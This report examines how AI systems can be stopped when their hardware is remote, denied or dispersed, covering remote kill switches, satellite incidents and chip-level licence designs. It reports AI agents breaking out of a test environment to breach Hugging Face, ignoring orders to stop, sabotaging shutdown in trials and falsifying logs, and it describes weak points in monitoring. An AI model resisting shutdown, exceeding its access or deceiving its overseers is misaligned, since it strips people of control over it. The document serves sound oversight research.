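# Shutting Down AI Systems Whose Hardware Cannot Be Reached

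## What does it take to stop an AI system, and what does physical access add?

Shutting down an AI system means ending the computation that runs it, everywhere it runs. A common reply to worries about dangerous AI is that somebody could simply unplug it, and this is a good reply for a computer in a known building. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three assumptions behind it: people identify the danger in time, the danger sits in components they can get at, and interrupting it creates no greater hazard. The second assumption requires physical access, meaning that people or their machines can reach the hardware and switch it off, disconnect it, remove it or destroy it. Such access is doubtful for satellites that carry AI chips, machines on the seabed, data centres in an unfriendly country, and thousands of private computers scattered over many countries.

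Governments have begun to legislate for stopping AI systems, though without much detail. The EU's AI Act requires a "stop" button or something similar on high-risk systems, and members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty laws, international agreements and company policies on AI and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. How an AI system runs determines what a stop button would have to act on.

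### What runs an AI system

A trained model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers stored as files on a disk. The files do nothing until a program copies the weights into the memory of AI chips, which are processors such as GPUs or TPUs that can handle the amount of arithmetic a large model needs. The chips then use the weights to turn incoming text or images into output, piece by piece. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model somewhere else.

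A model's output alone has no effect on the world. Perez explains that when someone asks a model to send an email, the model only outputs a request, and a separate, conventional program that holds the password to the mail account sends the email. An AI agent combines a model with such programs so that it can run code, browse the internet and use outside services with little supervision.

*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) describes the hardware in a data center. A server contains chips, memory and disks, and is roughly a desktop computer without a screen or keyboard. Servers are mounted in racks, where a power distribution unit supplies electricity and a network switch connects them to one another and to the internet. One Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip at the time, drew up to 700 watts, and a server with eight of them drew about 10 kilowatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. Cooling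 equipment removes the heat and uses 10 to 30 percent of the site's electricity. Batteries and diesel generators provide backup power if the grid fails.

Scheduling software decides which job runs on which server. In large installations, it often restarts a job on another machine when a server fails. This helps the owner keep jobs running, but it also makes a job harder to stop permanently.

Several companies may control different parts of the infrastructure an AI system runs on. In a colocation data centre, one firm owns the building, the power supply and the cooling, while its tenants own the servers. A cloud customer owns none of these and usually does not know where the servers are. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 guide for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control over a given means of stopping a system. This is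 not necessarily the company that built the model.

### Five ways to stop it

The least drastic method is to end the process, meaning the running program. An operator logs in and tells the operating system to kill it, or cancels the job in the scheduling software, and the chips go idle within seconds. This works only if the operator can log in, the connection to the server is up, and the operating system and scheduler have not been tampered with. If the AI system has administrator rights on the machine, the operator can't be sure that any of these conditions holds.

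Revoking an AI system's accounts limits what it can do, but its chips may keep computing. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) describes a commercial version, MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account and block the credentials the agent needs. Revocation works only on accounts that somebody knows about. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), points to signs that agents under test have already acquired and used credentials their operators didn't know about.

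Companies can also cut off users' access to a model. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so, as Perez recounts, it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after almost three weeks. Anthropic had kept the weights throughout and could restart the service at any time.

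Pulling an AI system's network cable, or disabling the port it plugs into, isolates the system from the outside. This may prevent further harm, but the system keeps running. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its response plan on this difference between isolating a system and stopping it. In the plan, "containment" takes away the system's freedom to operate but leaves it in existence, and "threat neutralization" then eliminates it. If authorities lift containment too early, they face the original threat again. Isolation works only if it closes every path, including any forgotten second cable or wireless link. It also cuts off the people trying to stop the system. Unless the server has a separate management connection, they will have to go to it in person to shut it down.

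Cutting the electricity stops the computation at once, whatever the software is doing. It also clears the chips' working memory, though files on disk survive. Someone has to open the right breaker, and the backup batteries and generators have to be off too. Cutting the cooling takes longer. The room heats up until the chips slow down, shut themselves off to prevent damage, or break. Pilz and Heim list fire as another danger of overheating.

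The last resort is to remove or destroy the hardware. Of the five methods, only this one can take away the stored weights along with the machine. If the weights remain, someone may be able to run the model again. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI afterwards "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" one of the models involved. That model has stopped, but whoever holds the key could run it again.

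The main reason not to start by cutting the power is that this affects everything else on the circuit. Cutting a building's power stops every other customer's jobs there, whereas ending one process disturbs only one job. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds that some tasks, such as driving, have to pass to another system when the AI stops.

### What physical access adds at an ordinary site

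To stop an AI system on site, "you literally unplug a cable," says Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, quoted in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Scientific American, September 2026). Unplugging a cable shortens the command path, which is everything a stop command passes through between the person who gives it and the circuit that cuts the computation. A command sent from an office passes through a login service, a network, management software and a controller in the server. Colgan and colleagues warn that an AI agent might compromise the IT systems that would carry a shutdown order. Perez concludes that a stop must rest on controls the agent "cannot alter, disable, or circumvent".

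Unplugging the hardware by hand comes close to that standard but probably falls a little short. Large data centres admit people through biometric scanners, which are themselves computers. The technician who pulls the plug acts on a phone call or message, which an attacker could forge. Colgan and colleagues add that a capable system could persuade, deceive or coerce the people in charge.

Physical access also lets a person confirm that the machines are off, by checking that the lights are out and the fans have stopped, and by putting a meter on the power cable. A remote operator can't tell whether a server that has stopped responding has lost power or has only lost its network link and is still computing. Software reports can also be false. In a scenario described by Colgan and colleagues, an agent gives falsified logs to the firm that runs it, so the firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong.

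People with physical access can cut the power when every other method has failed or nobody with a login is answering. On March 1, 2026, during Iranian missile and drone attacks on the United Arab Emirates, objects struck an Amazon data centre there and started a fire. 404 Media quoted an Amazon statement that the fire department had shut off the power to the facility and the generators. Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted* puts the strike at about 4:30 p.m. local time. At 9:41 p.m., Amazon was still waiting for permission to turn the power back on. The firefighters were not trying to stop an AI system, but they needed no password to stop whatever was running in the building, and they could keep it off while the owner wanted it on.

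Physical access is slower than sending a command, because people have to travel and each person can be in only one building at a time.

### Distance, denial and dispersal

Hardware can be out of reach for three quite different reasons, and each leaves different methods in working order.

Distance can prevent anyone from physically reaching a machine, such as a satellite or a capsule on the seabed, even if its location is known and its owner is willing to stop it. The owner can still end processes, revoke accounts and switch off power remotely as long as the command path works. But the owner can't unplug a cable, inspect the rack or fall back on physical access if remote commands fail.

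Denial means that somebody has physical access but will not use it or share it. Staff at a data centre in a foreign state could cut the power in minutes if their government wanted them to. Even a commercial site at home is hard to enter without permission. Pilz and Heim list barbed wire, vehicle controls, cameras and round-the-clock guards. Colgan and colleagues note that the operator of such a site may be "unwilling, unreachable, or compromised", and that a court order could remove the obstacle but would take time. An American court order may have no effect abroad.

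When an AI system is dispersed across many machines, each one may be easy to unplug, but nobody has a list of where they all are. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider it relatively straightforward, technically, to shut down a system that has stayed inside data centres. They are unsure whether shutdown is feasible at all for one that has spread widely over personal computers. Someone must first find the hardware, for instance from its internet address, and they say this could be effectively impossible. Even a system that nobody has hidden may be hard to locate. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so, as Colgan and colleagues observe, the sites that could run a system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have trained it.

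These reasons can combine. A satellite under a foreign flag is both distant and denied.

### Four tests of a stopping method

A shutdown is credible when others have good reason to expect that it would work and that someone would order it when needed. Four questions help to judge whether a shutdown is credible.

*Does the method work without the AI's cooperation?* Telling an agent to stop fails this test. Fortune (2026) reported in March that an agent used by Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure AI agents behave, began deleting her emails in bulk. It ignored repeated instructions to stop, until she did the digital equivalent of pulling the plug. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task. Most became more likely to do so when the researchers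 moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, which ranks above anything a user types. Perez cautions that the set-ups are stylised, and cites a benchmark of benign, realistic scenarios in which the rate was about 16 percent. That rate is still far too high for anyone to rely on an agent's compliance, but it does not measure how often an agent would manage to interfere with a cutoff at the rack.

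The *time to halt* is the time between the decision to stop a system and the end of its computation. Killing a process takes seconds, but it may take hours if a technician has to drive to the machine. Whether hours are acceptable depends on the system. Colgan and colleagues think that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up on other machines faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown. The time to halt doesn't include the time people take to notice a problem and decide what to do. According to Axios, OpenAI's responders must now pause an agent's activity unless they identify an alert about it as a false alarm within 30 minutes.

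*Can people test it beforehand?* An operator can practise ending a process every day, and can practise a power cut on one rack if an interruption is acceptable, but can practise destroying hardware only on spare hardware. A useful test also includes an opponent. This applies to monitoring too, because a cutoff that waits for an alarm can be no more dependable than the alarm. Axios reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several unknown vulnerabilities. In Anthropic's own trials of 40 simulated attacks, the monitoring caught only 8 in all ten attempts and missed half of the 40 in all ten.

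People who can stop an AI system may choose not to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents on June 27, 2026, weeks before the breach. The on-call staff investigated and decided that the run did not need to stop. Vermeer told Hall that even where a kill switch is trivial to build, companies have incentives not to use it, because a shutdown disrupts their operations and hurts their competitive position. People can also fail to act when they have no financial reason to hold back. Perez describes a man who was caught in an escalator at a Massachusetts station in February 2026 and later died. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button beside them.

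### The tests on a single rented server

Suppose a small company rents one server in a commercial data centre and runs an AI agent on it. The company has the logins, and the data centre's staff have the keys to the room. The times below are rough estimates.

| Method | Works without the AI's cooperation? | Time to halt | Testable beforehand? | Would its holder use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the process | Only if the agent cannot control the operating system | Seconds | Yes, at any time | Tenant: likely, once it sees a problem |
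| Revoke accounts | For known accounts only | None: the chips may keep computing | Yes | Tenant: likely, since it can undo the step |
| Cut the network | Yes, if no link remains | None: this is isolation | Yes | Tenant or data centre: likely |
| Cut power to the server | Yes | Minutes, with a technician on site | Yes, at the cost of a restart | Data centre: at the tenant's request, otherwise doubtful |
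| Remove the server | Yes | Minutes, once someone pulls the plug | Yes, at the cost of downtime | Data centre: seldom without a court order |

Cutting the power does well on the first three tests, and Vermeer's remark about the cable applies here. The weakness is the division between the two firms. The tenant knows what the agent is supposed to be doing, but may be reading logs that the agent has falsified. The technician can end the computation in minutes but has no reason to, because a server running a rogue agent looks like every other server in the row. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest working out in advance who owns each means of stopping and how to reach them. For one server, that requires a telephone number and an agreement about who may call it. Even then, cutting the power shuts the agent down completely only if no other copy is running elsewhere.

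## Can a stop command sent from far away be relied on?

When nobody can reach a machine, people have to halt it with a remote stop command, often called a kill switch, which they send over a communications link. Satellite operators routinely switch equipment on and off by radio, an old technique that usually works. It is much less dependable when something at the receiving end has broken or somebody is trying to interfere.

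### From the sender to the switch

The command path starts with a person who has the authority to stop the system. It can fail at this first step if that person is asleep, staff doubt that the order is real, or an impostor gives the order.

The operator's computer then signs the command. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute, and the distant hardware checks it with a matching public key. Each command also includes a counter or time stamp, so that the hardware can reject an old command that an attacker has recorded and sent again. If the operator loses the secret key, nobody can stop the machine, and anyone who steals a copy of the key can send a valid stop command. Requiring signatures from any two of three keyholders reduces both risks. If each keyholder can be reached 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, two signatures are available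 99.3 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent if there are only two keyholders and both must sign. A thief needs two keys in either case.

Next, the signal has to reach the hardware, by cable or by radio. A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, stays above the same point on the equator, and a command from a ground station below arrives in a little over a tenth of a second. A satellite in low orbit soon moves out of a station's range. *Glass Box at Orbit* (Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav, 2026) assumes ten minutes of ground contact in each 96-minute orbit, which leaves 86 minutes without any. A command issued at a random moment would have a 90 percent chance of falling in that gap. The average delay, including commands issued during contact, would be about 39 minutes. More ground stations, or other satellites that relay the signal, would shorten it.

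Barma and colleagues also expect an orbital data centre to have no ground contact and to run for weeks without human oversight. That seems unlikely for a commercial one, which has to send results to its customers. The link that carries the results could also carry a stop command. If commands share that link, the operator has to send the stop command before cutting the link to isolate the AI, because nobody can go up afterwards to shut it down by hand. An attacker can also block the command by jamming the radio frequency or damaging the ground station.

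At the far end, a receiver turns the signal back into a command and passes it to a controller, a small computer that carries it out. Servers on Earth have a similar management controller on the circuit board, which can switch the server off even if its operating system has crashed. Satellites usually carry spares of such parts, but the spares can fail too. The satellite operator PanAmSat lost control of its Galaxy IV satellite on May 19, 1998, when the main control processor failed. The backup had already developed a fault that nobody had noticed, and PanAmSat gave the satellite up the next day.

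The controller opens a switch on the power line to the chips. The switch can stick closed, or it may cut power to some machines and leave others running on a different line.

Finally, the operator needs to confirm that the computer is off. As with a server on the ground, a lack of response from a satellite doesn't prove this, and nobody can inspect the hardware in person. A current sensor on the power line can replace that inspection, provided its reading goes through the controller rather than the computer it measures.

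Each link in the path adds a chance of failure. If each of seven links works 99 percent of the time, the whole path works about 93 percent of the time. Adding a second, independent path would reduce the chance that both fail to about 0.5 percent. If one failure in ten hits both paths at once, that chance rises to about 1.1 percent. These numbers are illustrative and cover only accidental failures. An attacker would target the weakest link, so the risk from an attack depends on how hard that link is to break, not on how often it fails by chance.

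### Why the AI's computer should not handle its own stop command

Engineers divide a satellite into a bus and a payload. The bus supplies power, points the satellite, regulates its temperature and contains the control computer, which handles commands. The payload does the work that customers pay for, such as relaying television, taking pictures or, in an orbital data centre, running models on AI chips. A natural layout for an off switch is therefore one in which the receiver passes the stop command to the control computer, which opens a switch on the payload's power line without involving the payload's computers.

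If the stop command went instead to the computer that runs the AI, that computer would have to run the program that shuts it down. It might never do so if it had crashed or was overloaded, and an agent with administrator rights could delete the program. In the shutdown trials on thirteen models that Perez cites, some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, which was software they could reach. The AI cannot reach a receiver and a switch behind a separate controller as long as it cannot change the controller's software, keys or settings.

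Several convenient shortcuts give an AI a route to its own off switch. Administrators can often change a server's management controller from inside the server, so an AI agent with administrator rights can too. On a satellite, engineers may be tempted to let the AI help with flying, for instance by planning when to run jobs and when to save power, and the AI then needs a way to send instructions to the bus. They may also want to load new control software over the payload's link because it is faster.

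Separation on board the satellite does not protect the ground end of the command path. Colgan and colleagues warn that an agent might compromise the IT systems that carry a shutdown order, and this warning also applies to a satellite operator's control room. An agent that got into the control room's network could block the stop command there, without gaining access to the satellite's control computer.

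### Glass Box, a gate between the AI and the spacecraft

If an AI does give instructions to a spacecraft, something has to check them. Barma and colleagues propose a gate called Glass Box to do this, and have tried it only in simulation. They imagine a CubeSat, a small satellite of standard size, on which a neural network of at most 512 kilobytes chooses actions such as running a job or changing orbit. Every proposed action goes to the gate before it reaches any of the spacecraft's equipment.

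The gate tests each action against six rules. The action must leave at least half a watt of power to spare, the temperature must be between −20 and +70 °C, the battery must be more than 20 percent full, and the chance of a collision must be below one in ten thousand. The other two rules concern radiation faults and the network's confidence in its answer. If the action passes all six, the gate approves it and logs the reasons. After a minor violation, the gate substitutes a safe default action and alerts operators on the ground. After a serious one, it cancels the command and, if necessary, puts the spacecraft into safe mode, a minimal state in which it waits for instructions.

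Barma and colleagues prove that the work of checking grows in proportion to the number of rules and does not depend on the size of the AI model. A small, simple processor could therefore guard a very large model, and would be easier to inspect and keep separate than a larger one.

Glass Box filters what the AI does to the spacecraft but lets its computation continue. Its closest equivalent to a shutdown is the battery rule, which suspends AI jobs when the charge falls to 20 percent. An agent attacking computers on Earth from a satellite with a full battery and a normal temperature would not break any of the six rules. An operator could add a seventh rule blocking all AI jobs after a valid stop command arrives, but the gate would need control of the payload's power to enforce it against an uncooperative AI. The gate would also need to run on hardware the AI could not alter, and a simulation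 cannot show that the hardware meets this requirement.

### Galaxy 15: eight months without a working stop command

The best real example of a failed remote stop is Galaxy 15, a television satellite that Intelsat operated at 133 degrees west to serve North America. It stopped responding to commands on April 5, 2010, and also stopped sending telemetry, the measurements operators use to monitor a satellite's condition. Its payload kept working and rebroadcast any signal it received in its frequency band. *A Summary of the Galaxy 15 Incident* (Weeden, 2011) compares it to an "open microphone". Because nobody could correct its orbit, the satellite drifted east towards neighbouring satellites.

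Intelsat sent between 150,000 and 200,000 commands to regain control of the satellite, according to the trade newspaper SpaceNews. When these failed, the company tried to bypass the command path. For about 30 minutes on May 3, it transmitted a series of stronger signals meant to force the payload off by making the power system malfunction. It had only that long because signals that strong could endanger nearby satellites. The payload stayed on, and Intelsat admitted the next day that it had no other specific technical attempt in mind.

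The only option left was to wait for the power to run out. A satellite like Galaxy 15 keeps its orientation with spinning wheels, which gradually take up momentum until they can absorb no more. It should then turn away from the Earth, lose sunlight on its solar panels, and drain its battery. Estimates in May put this in late July or early August, but the satellite was still operating in October. *Runaway satellite poses threat to other satellites’ broadcasting ability* (2010), in Physics Today, explained that time spent in the Earth's shadow had slowed the process.

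Meanwhile, other operators had to move their satellites out of Galaxy 15's way, and Weeden counts 15 such manoeuvres between May and December. The interference was slight, though on December 6 it briefly interrupted a feed of weather data to the US National Weather Service. Galaxy 15 also carried a navigation payload for the US Federal Aviation Administration, and SpaceNews reported that the drift left the agency unable to provide the expected service to air traffic in Alaska.

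In mid-December the satellite finally lost its orientation. TV Technology's *Galaxy 15 Successfully Rebooted* reports that 95 percent of its electrical payload shut down for lack of power. On December 23 the battery drained completely and the command unit reset, as it was designed to do after a total loss of power. Once the panels faced the Sun again, the satellite restarted and began accepting commands. Intelsat's *Galaxy 15 Status Update* announced that it was in safe mode and no longer a threat to nearby satellites. It had been out of control for 262 days. The time to halt, measured from the attempt of May 3, was more than seven months.

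Intelsat blamed the failure on an electrostatic discharge (a spark from built-up charge) that corrupted the command software, and ruled out the Sun as a cause. Denig (2010) reports a large magnetic disturbance near the Earth 48 minutes before the failure, of a kind known to charge satellites, which is hard to reconcile with ruling out the Sun. Whatever the cause, the hardware was sound, and a restart repaired the satellite.

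The first lesson for AI hardware is that separating the bus from the payload, as the last few pages recommended, protects the controller from the payload but also lets the payload keep running when the controller fails. Galaxy 15's transponders needed electricity and a satellite pointing the right way, and they had both for eight months. AI chips in orbit would need much the same, plus cooling. A design that keeps the payload on unless a command turns it off has this weakness.

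Losing power did stop the satellite, but nobody chose when, and the forecast was wrong by more than four months. The satellite also came back on once its solar panels faced the Sun again. Intelsat then found that the command unit worked and the payload was off. An orbital data centre with the model weights still on its disks might restart its AI jobs automatically after a power failure, unless its engineers had designed the payload to stay off until controllers on the ground turn it on.

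Nothing on Galaxy 15 tried to keep it running. Its reaction wheels reached their limit because nobody could command the thrusters to relieve them. An AI with access to the thrusters might have relieved the wheels itself and kept the solar panels facing the Sun. Galaxy 15's payload was also easy to observe, because the problem was its radio signal, which international rules require operators to be able to switch off. Chips can keep computing in a satellite that has stopped transmitting, so radio silence would not show that an AI had shut down.

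Intelsat and the manufacturer, Orbital Sciences, wrote three software patches, mainly to keep the satellite responsive after a similar discharge and to make the payload shut itself down after 21 days without specific commands. In August 2022, Intelsat lost the command link again despite the patches, probably because of space weather. Via Satellite's *Intelsat Loses Command of Galaxy 15 Satellite* (2022) reported that both baseband electronics units, which process the commands, had probably locked up. The second unit could not serve as a backup because the same event disabled both. The payload kept transmitting until August 31, when, as Seradata's *Galaxy 15 payload shuts itself down* (2022) recorded, it turned itself off without a command, as programmed.

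### A stop channel in the wrong hands

A remote stop command can also work for someone who isn't authorized to send it. On February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. The United States, Britain and the European Union later blamed Russia. According to Viasat, the attackers got into the part of the network that staff use to manage it, then sent legitimate management commands to a large number of modems at once. These commands overwrote data that the modems needed to connect. The satellite was unharmed, but Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems.

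The attackers only had to capture the channel through which Viasat could change all the modems. Capturing a channel that sends stop commands to thousands of AI servers would be just as efficient. It would probably also be a more tempting target, because a hostile government could use it to halt a rival's AI in the first hour of a war. An AI agent that captured the channel could halt any other systems people were using to monitor the agent. Owners have good reason to worry, and some will prefer hardware without such a channel.

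Protection against false stops tends to make real ones harder. An extra signature, a waiting period or a rule that the command may come only from one building would all have hindered the KA-SAT attackers, but each is also something that can fail when a stop is needed. Limiting what the command can do is a precaution with a smaller drawback. Many of the KA-SAT modems needed replacing because the attackers' commands damaged their stored data. If a stop channel can only open a power switch, and cannot erase or rewrite anything, a false stop means an interruption and a restart for the owner. The drawback is that the weights also survive a genuine stop.

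Enercon, a German wind turbine maker, was among the customers the attack cut off. It lost remote monitoring and control of about 5,800 turbines, which kept producing electricity on their automatic settings. At an AI site, this would be worse than a shutdown, because the machines would keep running after the operator had lost contact with them.

### The Starlink disruption of October 2026

Unlike the Viasat case, in which an outsider took over the channel, the October 2026 restrictions came from the side that was supposed to control it. It was surprisingly hard to find out who had ordered them.

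Ukraine's forces depend on two satellite internet services from SpaceX, the commercial Starlink and the military Starshield. The Pentagon funds Starshield and SpaceX operates it, according to PBS News' *How Starlink disruptions affected Ukraine’s battlefield operations* (2026). On October 14, Ukrainian officials said that SpaceX had limited some services. Connections to drones dropped out for 10 to 20 seconds at a time, and the military cancelled some missions, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026). The next morning, Ukraine's Defence Ministry said the system was working again.

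That was only partly true. An adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky explained that SpaceX had fixed the outages but a speed cap remained (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*). Moving receivers worked only up to 100 miles per hour, too slow for many drones. Ukrainian officials complained that the restrictions made it harder to intercept Russian attack drones. On October 24 Zelensky announced that both services were back at the speeds Ukraine needed.

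Musk acknowledged SpaceX's part in restricting the commercial service on October 24, accusing Ukraine of violating the terms of use by using Starlink for offensive drone strikes. Ukrainian officials denied the accusation. Accounts differ on whether the White House was behind the limits on Starshield. Musk had said on October 14 that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, and that any limits were up to the military and ultimately the president. Meduza's *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (2026) reported that an anonymous White House source had said the administration had nothing to do with the disruption. Two days later, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) cited sources who said the administration was involved.

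President Trump denied ordering any restrictions, while Vice President Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk. Nine senators asked the Pentagon's inspector general to find out who had authorised the changes. He declined in a letter of October 27 and referred them to the Air Force, according to Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine* (2026). On November 12, the Ukrainian news site ForUA (2026) reported, 105 members of Congress expressed alarm at reports that Starshield was slow again. YAC News' *Senate Democrats demand Elon Musk preserve SpaceX records* (2026) reported that two days later, two Democratic senators were still pressing Musk to confirm by the end of the month that SpaceX had kept its records.

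Technically, the remote control worked well. Somebody was able to restrict a service across a country at war, even according to how fast a receiver was moving, and later lift the restriction, without going near a satellite or a terminal. Most of the uncertainty was about who was authorised to send the command. The public could not tell who held the role that Feldgoise and colleagues call the intervention owner, and for Starshield, several of the candidates said it was somebody else. An unclear chain of command is dangerous because it can let through a stop that nobody will take responsibility for, or delay one that everybody expects somebody else to order.

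The episode is weaker evidence about shutdown, because the restrictions changed what the network did for its users while the satellites and terminals stayed on. The operator of an orbital data centre could presumably cut off a customer just as quickly, but the customer's model might keep running until a separate command cut the power to the chips. The events in October did not test that kind of command.

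The Starlink disruption in Ukraine affected how willing people are to depend on a service that someone else can switch off. *Space CISOs Sound Alarm on Starlink Disruption in Ukraine* (Bernstein, 2026) reports that security chiefs in the space industry urged clear service terms and sovereign control. The Finnish satellite company Iceye announced that it would explore "sovereign satellite communications" with Nokia and the Ukrainian defence ministry. Customers of an AI provider may react similarly after a disputed shutdown and move their models to their own hardware, where the provider's stop command has no effect.

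## Can chips be made to stop unless permission is renewed?

A remote stop command fails if anything blocks it on the way. A chip with an expiring licence doesn't need a stop command, because it runs only while it holds a recent signed permission. The people in charge can halt it by not sending a new one. An AI agent that jams the radio link or takes over the ground station also blocks the renewals, so it cannot protect itself by cutting the link. The drawback is that an ordinary communications failure can halt a machine that was doing no harm.

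This is a form of dead man's switch, like the pedal that a train driver has to keep pressed.

### Timers that already fly in space

Many spacecraft carry a command-loss timer, which counts down and restarts whenever a command arrives from Earth. Its usual purpose is to save the spacecraft, not to shut it down. If the timer reaches zero, the on-board computer responds as if the radio has failed and tries to restore contact, for instance by switching to a spare receiver or putting the spacecraft into safe mode.

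The timer runs out whether the receiver has broken or controllers have sent nothing. In April 1978, after NASA's controllers had sent Voyager 2 no commands for a week, the timer ran out and the computer switched from a working receiver to the backup, which turned out to be faulty. The computer then switched back to the main receiver, which soon failed for good, and Voyager 2 has depended on the faulty backup ever since.

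The timer that turned off Galaxy 15's payload in 2022 is closer to what an AI site would need. But the timer ran in software, and an AI agent with access to that software could have kept resetting it. An expiring licence for AI chips puts the countdown in the chip's own circuits, and only a valid signature can extend it.

An orbital data centre could use both an expiring licence and a command-loss timer. The licence would apply only to the AI chips in the payload, while an ordinary command-loss timer on the bus would keep triggering attempts to restore contact. If the link broke, the AI chips would stop once their licence ran out, but the operator could still try to recover the satellite.

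### Inside an embedded off-switch

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) presents the most detailed design. It uses a dead man's switch because no "off" signal can reliably reach chips that are shielded, disconnected from the internet and in an unknown place. The design scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, among an AI chip's ordinary logic, and each block needs its own permission to keep working.

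A renewal starts when a block generates a nonce, a random number used only once. The chip's owner passes the nonce to an authoriser, which might be a national regulator or a group of countries. The authoriser signs it with a secret key, and the signed result is the licence. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer built permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid for that nonce, the block adds a set amount to a stored number called the usage allowance.

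Without the nonce, an owner could record one licence and reuse it forever. The nonces are 128 bits long, so repeats are extremely unlikely. Petrie estimates that even after about 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new nonce would match an old one is about one in 10<sup>25</sup>.

Each operation the block lets through lowers the usage allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work. That share can be as simple as adding numbers or sending a packet of data left or right depending on the first digit of its address, as long as the chip can't compute correctly without it.

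The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Unlike Galaxy 15, which restarted by itself, such a chip could not resume work after a power failure until it received new licences. This would keep an AI from coming back unnoticed, but it would also leave a healthy satellite idle after every brief power fault until its next contact with the ground.

Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of the chip, though fitting them in could complicate the physical design. Each renewal also requires the chip to send about 10 kilobytes of nonces, and the owner of a data centre with no outside connections may worry that secrets could leak with them.

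### Why thousands of blocks, and what they cannot protect against

Defenders of a computer usually have to stop every attack, because a single success is enough for the attacker. Petrie argues that thousands of blocks give the defender the advantage, because the attacker must disable them all without breaking the logic beside them. If an attacker's method gets past any one block 99 percent of the time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting past all 10,000 blocks is about 2 in 10<sup>44</sup>.

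Having many of these blocks on a chip protects best against attacks that work on one spot at a time. For example, a focused ion beam can cut and rejoin wires inside a chip, but the most common type is too coarse for the features of the latest AI chips, and the attacker would need to make thousands of accurate cuts per chip. Glitching uses a laser or a sudden change in voltage to make a circuit skip a check. The blocks can make their checks at random times so that a single pulse won't disrupt all of them.

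The blocks are no longer independent if one flaw affects them all. If someone can forge the signatures, 10,000 blocks give no more protection than one, and the manufacturer can't replace a method built into the silicon. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several types of block on each chip, including some that use no cryptography. In one variant, a block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence has to reveal 50 that the block picks at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the bits. To forge the next licence, they would have to guess about 25 unknown bits, which have some 33 million possible combinations. With a one-second delay built into each attempt, trying them all would take about a year.

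More blocks also mean more ways for a healthy chip to fail. If all 10,000 blocks must work, each can have only about a one-in-a-million chance of a fault for the chip to have a 99 percent chance of working. Petrie expects the methods chipmakers already use for other components to keep this risk down. This risk would be harder to manage in orbit, because radiation can corrupt stored numbers such as the usage allowance, and nobody can replace a chip that has locked itself.

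### Offline licences and sealed enclosures

A chip that verifies signatures itself does not need a live connection to the authoriser. Somebody can carry the nonces out of the building on a storage device and bring the licences back. RAND researchers have described such a scheme, called offline licensing. Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that their version cuts a chip to 1 percent of its normal performance when the licence expires. A thousand such chips would still perform as well as ten normal ones. This may be enough to make smuggling chips unprofitable, but it does not shut down an AI, which could keep running slowly or move onto fewer chips.

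FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee), a design Petrie developed with three colleagues, places a second processor between the AI chip and the outside world to check all the instructions and data that pass. The device sits in a sealed enclosure, and if sensors detect someone breaking in, it wipes its secrets and can blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip. It can also enforce more detailed rules than on or off, such as a limit on total computation.

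A single guarded processor is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but an attacker who defeats it defeats the whole system. Ansari adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much routing all its traffic through a second processor would slow the AI chip. The FlexHEG team says it is confident that some variant is feasible, but warns that strong physical security could take several years.

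None of these designs is in use, though some of their components are.

| Mechanism | What happens when permission runs out | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxy 15's payload timer | The payload switches off after 21 days without specific commands | Used in orbit |
| Intel On Demand | Nothing stops: customers buy a licence to unlock extra processor features | Sold commercially |
| Security features of the Nvidia H100 | Nothing: the chip can prove which software it has loaded, but needs no renewal | On the market |
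| Offline licensing | Performance falls to 1 percent | Design |
| Embedded off-switch | Essential logic stops | Design |
| FlexHEG | The guard processor can block the AI chip | Design |

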